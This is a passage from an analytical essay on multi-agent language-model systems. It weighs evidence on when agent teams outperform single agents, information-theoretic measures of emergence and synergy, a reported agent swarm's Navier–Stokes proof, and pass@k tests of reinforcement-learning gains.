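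Kim and colleagues attribute the losses on crafting to each step depending on the last. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gandhi and colleagues' trained tree did far better than a single agent on hard tasks in a similar crafting game. Those tasks took hundreds of steps, and the model had been trained to delegate. In Kim and colleagues' example, a single agent made a diorite wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. The team used one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The losses seem to arise when untrained models divide a task that is too short to need dividing.

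The budgets may not have matched as closely as intended. Kim and colleagues write that every system had the same total of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt. Yet a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 combined. The single agent and the centralised team also had nearly the same overall success rate, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which is possible only if the team used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams did worse than the single agent on crafting despite using more computation, and some of their gain on financial research may have come from the extra computation.

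### The 45 per cent threshold

To predict when a team will help, Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results. In this model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *z*

where *z* is the single agent's score on the task, in standard deviations above the average. The benefit falls to zero when *z* is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 per cent. Above that, adding agents makes the predicted result worse. The threshold correctly separated gains from losses in 94 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks.

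The threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. Single agents solved 63 per cent of the office tasks, well above the threshold, but decentralised teams still did slightly better, at 66 per cent. Results on the same benchmark tend to resemble one another, and there were only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The term that passed this stricter test shows only that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well on, although Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding. Some of the pattern is arithmetic, since an agent that already solves 60 per cent of its tasks can't improve by 80 per cent.

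The title of the study's published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), is true of a given task, but a better model can also attempt harder tasks, on which its score may be below the threshold again. Collaboration still helped newer models when Kim and colleagues tested them on web research. GPT-5.2 solved 45 per cent alone and 48 per cent in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36 to 50 per cent and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48.

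### How well the model predicts

The statistical model explains about 37 per cent of the variation in scores it was not fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent, so the detailed measures of coordination, such as how many messages the agents exchanged, add very little.

The predictive model does better at choosing among the five arrangements. It picked the best one for 87 per cent of the combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back, compared with 54 per cent for a rule that used only the language model's ability. But those combinations came from the same six benchmarks. For each of the three newer language models, it wrongly recommended the hybrid team. The hybrid teams solved 39 to 44 per cent of the tasks, while the best teams solved 48 to 50 per cent. Kim and colleagues also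 acknowledge that the predictive model is poor at predicting absolute scores on a kind of task that it wasn't fitted to.

### What the error figures mean

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, which had no central check, and 4.4-fold in centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the records of each run, of how much extra work the agents' failures caused. They are not counts of wrong answers. A single agent already fails on about half the tasks, so the share of failed tasks could not have risen much more than twofold, and it rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. In the statistical model, the estimated error growth had no significant effect on scores by itself.

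Central checking did reduce one common mistake, leaving out a fact that an agent had already established. This happened in 24.1 per cent of cases in independent teams and 8.3 per cent in centralised ones. Unlike a process that only joins answers together, a coordinator that reads every agent's work can notice what is missing.

Coordination also uses up a fixed budget quickly. In these experiments, the total number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for its own reasoning. A coordinator and three workers sharing 4,800 tokens have about 1,200 each, or a few pages of text. The conclusion may not apply to teams whose members can each write millions of tokens.

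### Two million agents that seldom reply

MoltBook is a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment with no coordinator. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether this society could do anything that its best members could not do alone. They added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members, to post problems, then watched how the others responded.

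The hardest tier tested joint reasoning with 2,158 very difficult academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that most often power MoltBook's agents, got 7.0 and 15.7 per cent right working alone. On MoltBook, at least one comment had the right answer for 0.19 per cent of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14 per cent.

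Those figures are so low because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments. Of the 35 questions that did receive comments, four had at least one correct comment, and the discussion as a whole was right on three. The two models working alone got five and seven of them right. More than three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. Li and colleagues also removed any explicit answers from the discussions and showed nine models what remained. Three improved, five got worse and one stayed the same.

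The second tier tested whether agents could combine information. Li and colleagues posted 103 school mathematics problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Ninety-three of the posts got no outside reply, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted an answer were correct. In the third tier, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 such posts, 35 got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the others continued the sequence correctly.

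Li and colleagues conclude that the society fails because its agents interact too rarely and too superficially, not because they lack ability. The second tier supports this well, since the few agents that tried to combine the facts nearly always succeeded. Threads across the platform seldom went beyond one round of replies, even under popular posts.

The test is good evidence that having many agents is not enough to produce collective intelligence, but weak evidence about process trees, where a child has to work on the task it receives. MoltBook also doesn't select for solving problems, so agents can ignore hard questions without penalty. The size of the society is misleading too, because only about a hundred comments addressed the hardest questions.

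### When agents choose how to cooperate

In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language-model agents trying to improve could use tokens either to act or to study skills their peers had developed. The agents built on one another's skills, but when they chose which peers to learn from, they did no better than independent learners that used the same number of tokens. The paper compares this with the result in economics that people have less reason to seek out information if they can freely observe what others have found.

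SwarmWorld, an experiment by Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler, had a more favourable result. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes hundreds of initially identical agents that share a simulated space, where they collect materials and build and program devices. The experimenters then remove the agents, and a simulator tests whether the devices keep working under disturbances that the agents never saw. The agents learned about existing technology mostly by observing devices, not by talking. Biologists use the term stigmergy for this kind of coordination through traces left in a shared environment.

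The SwarmWorld agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators, although nobody had assigned these roles. This resembles the division of labour in Hayek, where agents became cleaners, stackers and closers. The SwarmWorld agents had an advantage over Hayek's, since a language model's training text describes many societies with explorers and builders.

Pal, Wang and Buehler compared the society with the best result from agents that searched in isolation, which shows what interaction adds beyond having many agents. The society developed a wider range of devices that coped better with disturbances, but isolated search remained competitive at producing the best single device. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the advantage is "bounded". Interaction helps most when success depends on building and maintaining a collection of technologies, and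 not when the aim is "only to find one record-setting object".

The most celebrated success of a large team of agents is a proof of a famous theorem. The evidence above suggests that many isolated attempts might find such a proof about as well as a society would, because a proof is closer to a record-setting object than to a collection of technologies.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

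In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. They proved that, according to the equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups and gave them different versions of several famous problems. Agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and the proof was ready 88 hours after the first agents started.

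People in effect did part of the root's job by deciding what to work on and which results to share. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and showed them the new result. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also replaced the model with a better-trained version during the run.

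The agents sent 2.7 million messages about the problem and wrote around 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents worked throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent about three messages an hour. They sent one message for every 48,000 tokens, so each agent did a lot of work alone between messages. Their budgets were also about 10,000 times larger than those of the teams Kim and colleagues studied, so the results from those teams are a poor guide to what a swarm of this kind can do.

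The agents also relied on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions, or "layers", into one that blows up, but the outside force in their construction was not smooth enough for the prize problem, so the remaining step was to find a version with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

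A second dispute concerns unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of several AI models. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex and asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on them. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as saying that he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

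This dispute affects what the swarm's success shows about organisation, though the proof is correct either way. If useful ideas had reached the model through training, the agents would have started closer to the solution, and their organisation would have contributed less. Even the rumour was useful, because it suggested that such problems could be solved.

### What the organisation can take credit for

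OpenAI doesn't report a single-agent run with the same total computation. Such a run would take about a century. Smaller comparisons, such as those by Lin and by Park and colleagues, have had conflicting results.

Toby Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is worth giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Going from one agent to ten thousand takes four tenfold increases, so by this rough estimate the whole swarm would be worth 81 to 625 times the tokens of one member. A lone agent would need between ten months and six years to match it. OpenAI would therefore have used 16 to 120 times as much computation as one agent would have needed, in order to finish in four days. That would support Naam's view that extra agents mainly save time. But Ord's figures come from much smaller groups, and the calculation assumes that one agent could work on a problem for years without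 losing track of it.

SwarmWorld's comparison is more practical. Researchers could run equal numbers of agents with and without messages, for the same time and with the same number of tokens. If the isolated agents proved the theorem as often, communication would have added nothing, and the large number of attempts would explain the success. If only the communicating agents proved it, their organisation would explain some of the success. Another run without the prompts that people prepared from the groups' results would show how much of that organisation came from the agents.

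Repeating the whole Navier–Stokes effort would be expensive, since Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that it cost millions of dollars. The earlier problem about fluids without viscosity would be a much cheaper test, because it took less than a hundredth as many hours of agents' work. A single agent could do that much work in about seven months. Researchers would have to use a version of the model from before the solution was published and remove the solution from anything it could read, so that the agent couldn't look up the answer.

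## Measuring whether the whole carries information that its parts do not

A team may outscore a single agent because its members' contributions fit together or because one member happened to be good, and comparing the scores doesn't show which. Some researchers try to measure this directly with information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. They look for synergy, which is information the parts carry only jointly.

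### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information, measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, and so does a trip with an even chance of working out. The flight process's report carries one bit about the trip if reading it tells you whether the trip will work out, and zero bits if the chances are still even afterward.

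With two reports, it also matters how they share the information. In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition, which splits what parts A and B carry about an outcome into four amounts:

information in A and B together = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either part, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) gives eyesight as an example. Someone who closes one eye still sees colour, which is redundant information, but loses the sense of depth that comes from combining the two views, which is synergistic.

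Let A and B be two fair coin flips, and let the outcome be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only one flip has even odds of guessing the outcome, so A and B each carry zero bits about it. The two flips together determine the outcome, so jointly they carry one bit, all of it synergy. If A and B are instead both copies of the outcome, each carries the full bit and the second adds nothing, so all the information is redundant.

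Most cases mix redundant, unique and synergistic information, and separating them requires an extra rule. An experimenter can calculate how much information A carries, how much B carries and how much they carry together, but these three quantities can't determine four unknowns: the redundancy, the information unique to A, the information unique to B and the synergy. A common rule sets the redundancy equal to A's information or B's, whichever is smaller. Suppose the flight and hotel processes each succeed half the time, independently, and the trip needs both. Each process's success carries 0.31 bits about the trip, and the two together carry 0.81. The common rule gives 0.31 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.50 bits of synergy.

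*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) applies a different measure to the same case and finds 0.31 bits of synergy. This measure counts only the information about the outcome that someone could disclose without revealing anything about either part. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and some of the properties they want a measure to have are incompatible, so Riedl and Rosas think none is best for every purpose.

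### Three tests for a system that changes over time

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) applies the decomposition to prediction. It takes a summary variable that describes the whole system, such as the centre of a flock of birds, and compares what this variable and the individual parts predict about the system's later state. The summary can be computed from the states of all the parts, so it contains no extra information at any one moment. It may still predict something that no single part predicts.

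In one example, a row of bits changes at random, except that its parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) tends to stay the same. No single bit helps predict its own future value or any other bit's, but the parity of the whole row helps predict its future parity.

Rosas, Riedl and their colleagues use three tests:

1. Emergence capacity is the synergy that the parts carry about the system's future. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has some emergent summary variable exactly when this amount is above zero, so nobody has to guess the variable first. In practice, researchers usually calculate it for pairs of parts.
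2. The unique-information criterion takes a particular summary variable and asks whether it carries information about the system's future that no single part has. This follows the definition most closely, but it requires the full statistics of all the parts.
3. The practical criterion takes how well the summary variable predicts its own future and subtracts how well each part predicts that future. In symbols, Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xᵢ; V′), where I is mutual information, V is the summary now, V′ is the summary later and Xᵢ is part *i* now. A score above zero is enough to establish emergence in this sense.

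Rosas and colleagues applied the practical criterion to the Game of Life. They aimed two known patterns at each other on a small grid, ran the game for 1,000 steps, and used the types of pattern present as the summary variable. The score was 0.58, which agrees with the common view that gliders and similar patterns are more than a way of describing cells. They also got a positive score for a macaque's brain activity, where the summary variable was the part of the signal from 64 electrodes that predicted the animal's wrist position.

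A negative score is inconclusive, because the subtraction removes shared information once for every part that holds it. Suppose ten processes jointly carry one bit of synergy about a tree's next state, and each also carries the same 0.2 bits about that state. The whole then predicts 1.2 bits, but the ten separate predictions add up to 2 bits, so the score is −0.8 bits despite the synergy.

This happens with real data. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) analysed other researchers' recordings of six groups of ten fish. Each group was visibly swimming as a school, but the practical criterion gave an average of −0.01. When Sas and colleagues added back the information shared by all ten fish in a group, which the formula had subtracted too often, the average rose to 0.98. For simulated flocks that circled rigidly, it rose from −1.39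 to 0.66. A complete correction put the rigid flocks above the more flexible ones that had scored highest before. However, the correction requires choosing a rule for redundancy, a choice the original criterion avoids. Copies of one model are likely to share a great deal of information, so the uncorrected score for a tree of them could easily be negative whatever the tree was doing.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

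Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these ideas to groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react alike, the total keeps jumping over the target, so some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

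Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game and recommended halving the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a job and a personality. The third added an instruction to consider what the other agents might do.

Language-model agents can seem coordinated just because they all respond to the same feedback, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the data. One kind swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which destroys any stable roles. Another rearranged blocks of rounds, which breaks up coordination over time.

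On the emergence-capacity test, about 32 per cent of groups individually showed significant synergy, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Only 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed the practical criterion, although the scores of all the groups taken together were significantly above zero.

Agents with personas developed more distinct and lasting habits, such as always guessing low, and the instruction to think about others strengthened this effect. The guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. But adding the third agent's guesses did not improve on the prediction from the best pair, so the groups seem to have become stable through shared alignment rather than an intricate division of labour.

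The three prompts didn't produce significantly different success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups would succeed, but their interaction did (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets the redundancy as agreement on the goal and the synergy as complementary contributions, and concludes that groups need both. Riedl measured both over the first ten rounds only, because groups that keep failing play for longer and have more time to develop coordination.

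Some of the results depend heavily on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and corrected for simple time trends, the first two prompts showed significant synergy and the third did not. When the correction instead used simulated agents that follow the feedback without coordinating, only the third showed it. Riedl reasonably considers the second correction stricter, but because the choice of correction can reverse the ranking of the prompts, the measure gives only weak evidence about any one of them.

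One of the robustness checks also has a problem. Riedl describes the common redundancy rule as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But with two parts, synergy equals the joint information minus A's information minus B's, plus the redundancy, so overestimating redundancy overestimates synergy by the same amount. This happened for the trip, where the common rule gave 0.50 bits and the other measure gave 0.31.

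Riedl states that the study didn't test whether a team beats one agent. A single agent that could choose the total would find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. When Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, the groups succeeded in only 51 to 75 per cent of games. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops after learning that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, because they didn't consider that the others had changed their guesses. The synergy in this game helps agents overcome a difficulty that exists only because the game splits the task among them.

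### Synergy as a minimum requirement

Riedl and Rosas argue for a stricter standard across AI research, under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This improves on looking for sudden jumps in test scores because researchers must name the parts, the outcome and the comparison. It also excludes perfect clones that always act alike, since they can provide only redundant information. Copies of one model could still pass if their different contexts led them to contribute different things.

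Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy between pairs of components in several families of language models. The components were attention heads and "experts", sections of a network that the model uses only for some tokens. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the first and last ones. Networks with random weights did not show this concentration of synergy, so it must develop during training. Removing the synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones did. Reinforcement learning also produced larger gains when it adjusted the synergistic regions, but training on worked examples showed no such advantage.

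The ablations make this much stronger than a correlation, because they show that models depend on the synergistic components. The measurements are coarse, since they cover only pairs of components and record the size of each component's output but not its content. The parts were also trained together inside one network, so the study doesn't show that connecting several finished models would create a similar core.

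Riedl and Rosas also discuss a study in which people answered questions with an AI's help and improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. On such questions, the AI's own answers carry almost no information about success, so there can be hardly any redundant information or information unique to the AI. The remaining information must come from the person alone or from synergy, and comparing the same people's performance with and without the AI helps to separate the two. This method needs no full decomposition, and it could work for a tree if researchers chose tasks on which no single process's report predicted success.

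Riedl and Rosas count it as synergy even when the AI just reminds people of things they already knew, because the knowledge affects the answer only when the person and the AI interact. Their definition is consistent, but it makes synergy a poor sign of a new ability. A root that reminds a leaf to use something the leaf learned in training would also produce synergy.

They answer several objections to the standard itself. One is that decomposition needs too much data and that simpler measures are good enough. They agree that researchers should keep using simpler measures, but say that the decomposition shows what each one measures. For example, O-information, one of these simpler measures, gives only the balance between synergy and redundancy, so a change in it could mean more synergy or less redundancy. Another objection is that networks, teams of agents, and pairs of people and AIs work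 in very different ways. They agree, and propose testing whether predictions from the same ideas hold in all three. One prediction is that when a network suddenly goes from memorising its training examples to handling new ones, its internal information will shift from redundancy to synergy.

These replies make a good case for the vocabulary but a weaker one for the measurements, because most of the evidence comes from pairs of parts and depends on a disputed choice of redundancy rule.

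### Hoel's causal emergence

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a different measure, effective information, to test whether a summary of a system can have stronger causal relationships than the full description. An experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and calculates how much information the chosen state carries about the next one. If a coarse-grained version of the system scores higher than the detailed one, the system shows causal emergence.

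*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) describes a system with eight states. Seven of them lead at random to any of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. The next state has 3 bits of uncertainty overall, and knowing the current state leaves an average of 2.46, so the effective information is 0.54 bits. If we merge the seven states into one, we get two states that each always lead to themselves. This removes the noise and raises the effective information to 1 bit.

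Critics object to starting the system in every state equally often. The experimenter starts it in the eighth state one time in eight under the detailed description, but one time in two under the merged description. If the detailed system also started in the eighth state half the time, its effective information would be exactly 1 bit, and the gain would disappear. Rosas and colleagues point out that a summary can never carry more ordinary mutual information about its own future than the full state carries about the system's future. They also object that Hoel's method can count transitions that the real system never makes.

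Hoel's critics and defenders still disagree. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, stood by his criticism after a five-page response from Hoel, while *a primer on causal emergence* attributes the criticism to a misunderstanding. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, found cases of causal emergence with each of more than a dozen other measures of causation, so the result doesn't depend on effective information alone.

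*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory to measure how reliably causes produce their effects and how far each effect depends on a particular cause. The revision credits several scales of a system instead of choosing a single best one. It still treats all states at a given scale as equally likely, because Hoel argues that a causal analysis should consider what would happen in states the system rarely visits. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports another objection: the philosopher Joe Dewhurst argues that the original theory provides better causal explanations but doesn't identify new causal powers.

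A good summary of a process tree would be useful whichever side is right. If the nights in each city and the money left predict what the tree does next, an engineer can use them to control it. But calculating effective information would require knowing how the tree behaves from every possible state, and nobody can list those states for a set of language models. The choice of summary also matters, and *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats it as part of the theory. A high score wouldn't indicate intelligence, since the eight-state system has one and does nothing intelligent.

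### Synergy without a new ability

Synergy has the same limitation. The two inputs of an XOR gate, which is a few transistors on a chip, carry one bit of synergy about its output. This is the most a yes-or-no output allows, but nobody would call the gate intelligent. The table compares the gate with some ordinary situations in a process tree, using the common redundancy rule. None of these cases contains any unique information.

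| Case | One part alone | Both parts | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR gate | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Trip that needs a flight and a hotel, each found half the time | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Two leaves that check whether a fare fits the budget, each right 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Two leaves that always give the same, correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

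In the second case, the tree only adds up two pieces of work, and in the third it repeats a check. Both are examples of accumulated competence, yet both show synergy, so requiring synergy would exclude very few of the trees that sceptics have in mind.

The practical criterion can also give a positive score when the parts are unrelated. Suppose two coins lie untouched on a table, and the summary variable is the number of heads. Before anyone looks, this number has 1.5 bits of uncertainty, and it predicts its own future perfectly. Each coin carries 0.5 bits about it, so Ψ is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The total cost of a trip could also get a positive score, even if the flight and hotel processes never exchanged a message. Yet a total is what Lewes called a resultant, as opposed to an emergent. Choosing another redundancy rule doesn't help, because Rosas and colleagues proved that a positive score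 implies emergence, as they define it, under every rule that meets their conditions.

To control for this, a researcher could combine the flight process's records from one run with the hotel process's records from another, so that the two can't have influenced each other. If the mixed records score as high as the real ones, the synergy comes from how the researcher added things up. Only synergy beyond that found in the mixed records would suggest that the processes had adjusted to each other.

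The result also depends on what counts as a part. In the XOR example, we could describe the two flips by A and by whether B differs from A. This description contains the same information, but its second part equals the outcome, so the synergy becomes unique information. Mediano and colleagues consider this desirable, since the results of a theory about parts and wholes should depend on the choice of parts. Process trees are easier to divide than brains because each process has its own inputs and outputs, but a researcher still has to decide whether the itinerary process and its two children are one part or three.

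The biggest practical obstacle is how quickly the number of amounts to calculate grows with the number of parts. Two parts give 4 amounts, three give 18, five give 7,579 and six give about 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more parts, and even the small tree for the Portugal trip has six processes. Analyzing only pairs of parts keeps the calculation manageable but can miss synergy entirely. For example, if the outcome depends on whether the number of heads among three coins is odd or even, no pair of coins carries any information about it.

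Trees of language models add two problems. The models' reports are text, which researchers would have to reduce to a few categories before calculating anything. Gandhi and colleagues' system also builds a new tree for each task, so the third child in one run may have nothing in common with the third child in the next.

A feasible study would use a tree with a fixed shape and three or four children, run it thousands of times on similar tasks, and record whether each child's report was right and whether the root succeeded. Repeating this before and after training would show whether selection had changed how much information the reports carried jointly. The children would probably also become more reliable during training, which alone changes the synergy. In the trip example, raising each child's success rate from 50 to 90 per cent lowers the synergy under the common rule from 0.50 to 0.42 bits,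 even though the trip's success rate rises from 25 to 81 per cent. Researchers would therefore need to compare trees whose children are equally reliable, or they could mistake an improvement in the children for a change in the tree's organisation.

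## Behavioural tests that separate a new capability from accumulated competence

Measuring synergy takes thousands of detailed records and a choice between disputed formulas. Researchers can also judge a tree by comparing its behaviour with that of something simpler, such as a single copy given many attempts or the same tree with its wiring scrambled. Each of these tests can mislead, but in different ways, so it helps to run several.

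### Surprise

The simplest test relies on an observer's surprise. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999), in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, modelled it on Turing's test for intelligence because emergence, like intelligence, had no agreed definition. A designer builds a system by describing how its components interact locally. An observer, who may be the same person, knows this design completely but describes the running system in different terms. The system counts as emergent if the observer can't easily see how the design leads to the behaviour and is therefore surprised.

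One of their examples is Langton's ant, which walks over a grid of black and white cells. It paints a white cell black and turns right, or paints a black cell white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves, it builds a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. The ant passes the test, but a wall-following robot fails because its designers gave it two behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, and anyone who knows both can work out the result.

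Like Chalmers's account of weak emergence, the test depends on the observer, whose surprise fades with knowledge. Ronald and colleagues wrote that simulated flocks of birds clearly passed the test in 1987 but might no longer pass, because computer graphics had made the technique familiar. They accepted this dependence and suggested considering how long the surprise lasts.

Trained systems pass the test of lasting surprise too easily. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) counts neural networks that recognise handwriting as passing, because an observer who knows every connection still can't fully explain how they classify new examples. A single language model would also pass, just as it meets Bedau's definition of weak emergence. Ronald and Sipper also proposed a more modest use for the test, which is to require stricter testing of products that pass before they are sold.

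### Prediction from parts

Surprise is more informative if the observer writes down a forecast first. Researchers measure each part alone, choose a rule for combining the results, and record the forecast before running the whole system.

Suppose the flight and hotel processes each succeed on 90 per cent of trips when tested alone, and a trip needs both. If their failures are independent, the forecast for the whole tree is 81 per cent, and a tree that scores 81 per cent has shown only accumulated competence. The tree could also score 90 per cent without any new ability if both processes always fail on the same trips. If it scores 95 per cent, at least one process must be doing better inside the tree than it did alone, and researchers would need to explain the improvement.

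Anchan and Sen made a forecast of this kind for their relay of bookkeeping agents. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) uses simulation to do the same for swarms of agents. Chai represents a task as a graph of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are complete. In a typical swarm, a coordinator starts a new agent on a waiting step whenever an existing agent runs out of steps. Chai scores each run by the share of steps completed and by the value of the best step, because some explorers want to cover everything and others want one excellent result.

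The graphs imitate a search for a good way to train an AI model. Each step modifies an earlier training recipe and may combine it with others. Near the start, about five changes in six are improvements, but in the deepest layer only about one in three is. Chai fitted the pattern of connections to two real searches, one for training a language model and one for training an image generator. In simulated graphs the same sizes as the real ones, the best recipe was 94 and 88 per cent of the way down, compared with 94 and 92 per cent in the real searches.

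The structure of the graph also limits how much time a swarm can save. A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and a step takes from 1 unit of time in the top layer to 10 in the bottom one. The longest chain therefore takes about 94 units and all the steps together take about 3,000, so a swarm of any size can finish at most about 30 times faster than one agent.

If a real swarm does no better than such a simulation, dividing up the steps is enough to explain its advantage over one agent. But the simulation's graph already includes any steps the agents invented, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that they invented nothing. A wrong forecast is also ambiguous, because the forecaster may have misjudged how often the parts fail together.

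### Repeated sampling

A trained system may solve a problem that one untrained copy of the model fails, but the copy may just have been unlucky. Researchers can check by giving it many independent attempts. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A copy that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

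In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to single models trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

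Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems, while its trained version has a 90 per cent chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 54 per cent on average and the base model 5 per cent. With 100 attempts at each, the trained model solves only 60 per cent and the base model 99 per cent. Training has made the model much more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

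Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model choose good solutions more often but gives it no new ones. They expected critics to attribute the base model's rare successes to lucky guesses, so they read the reasoning behind those successes on a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest questions the model had answered, at least one solution was soundly reasoned.

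On other tests, guessing is a serious problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used probability questions with only 30 possible answers, and the base model solved all of them within 8,192 attempts. Random guessing would have a 97 per cent chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a problem as solved only if the model solves it in at least a chosen share of attempts. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 15 per cent of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and the best trained model solved 34 per cent. A high threshold measures reliability, however, so the best threshold for detecting a new ability is just above the rate of lucky guesses.

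Another remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer, but people or a program that verifies proofs would have to do the checking, rather than a language model. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that when researchers inserted errors into the reasoning, language models acting as judges accepted almost as many solutions as before.

Later work on mathematics and physics mostly supports Yue and colleagues. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting models and divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all of eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test, and even that overstates the gain from new abilities, because a model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a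 problem fails all eight attempts 43 per cent of the time. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5 per cent of those successes held up.

The strongest replies come from tasks in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. Finding a film director's nationality, for example, takes one search for the director and a second that depends on the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the base model never solved, and failed one that the base model solved. Chance alone would split six questions at least this unevenly about 22 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence. Firmer evidence comes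 from comparing the trained model with one that learned by imitating worked solutions to the same training questions. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the imitating model failed, and failed only one that the imitating model solved.

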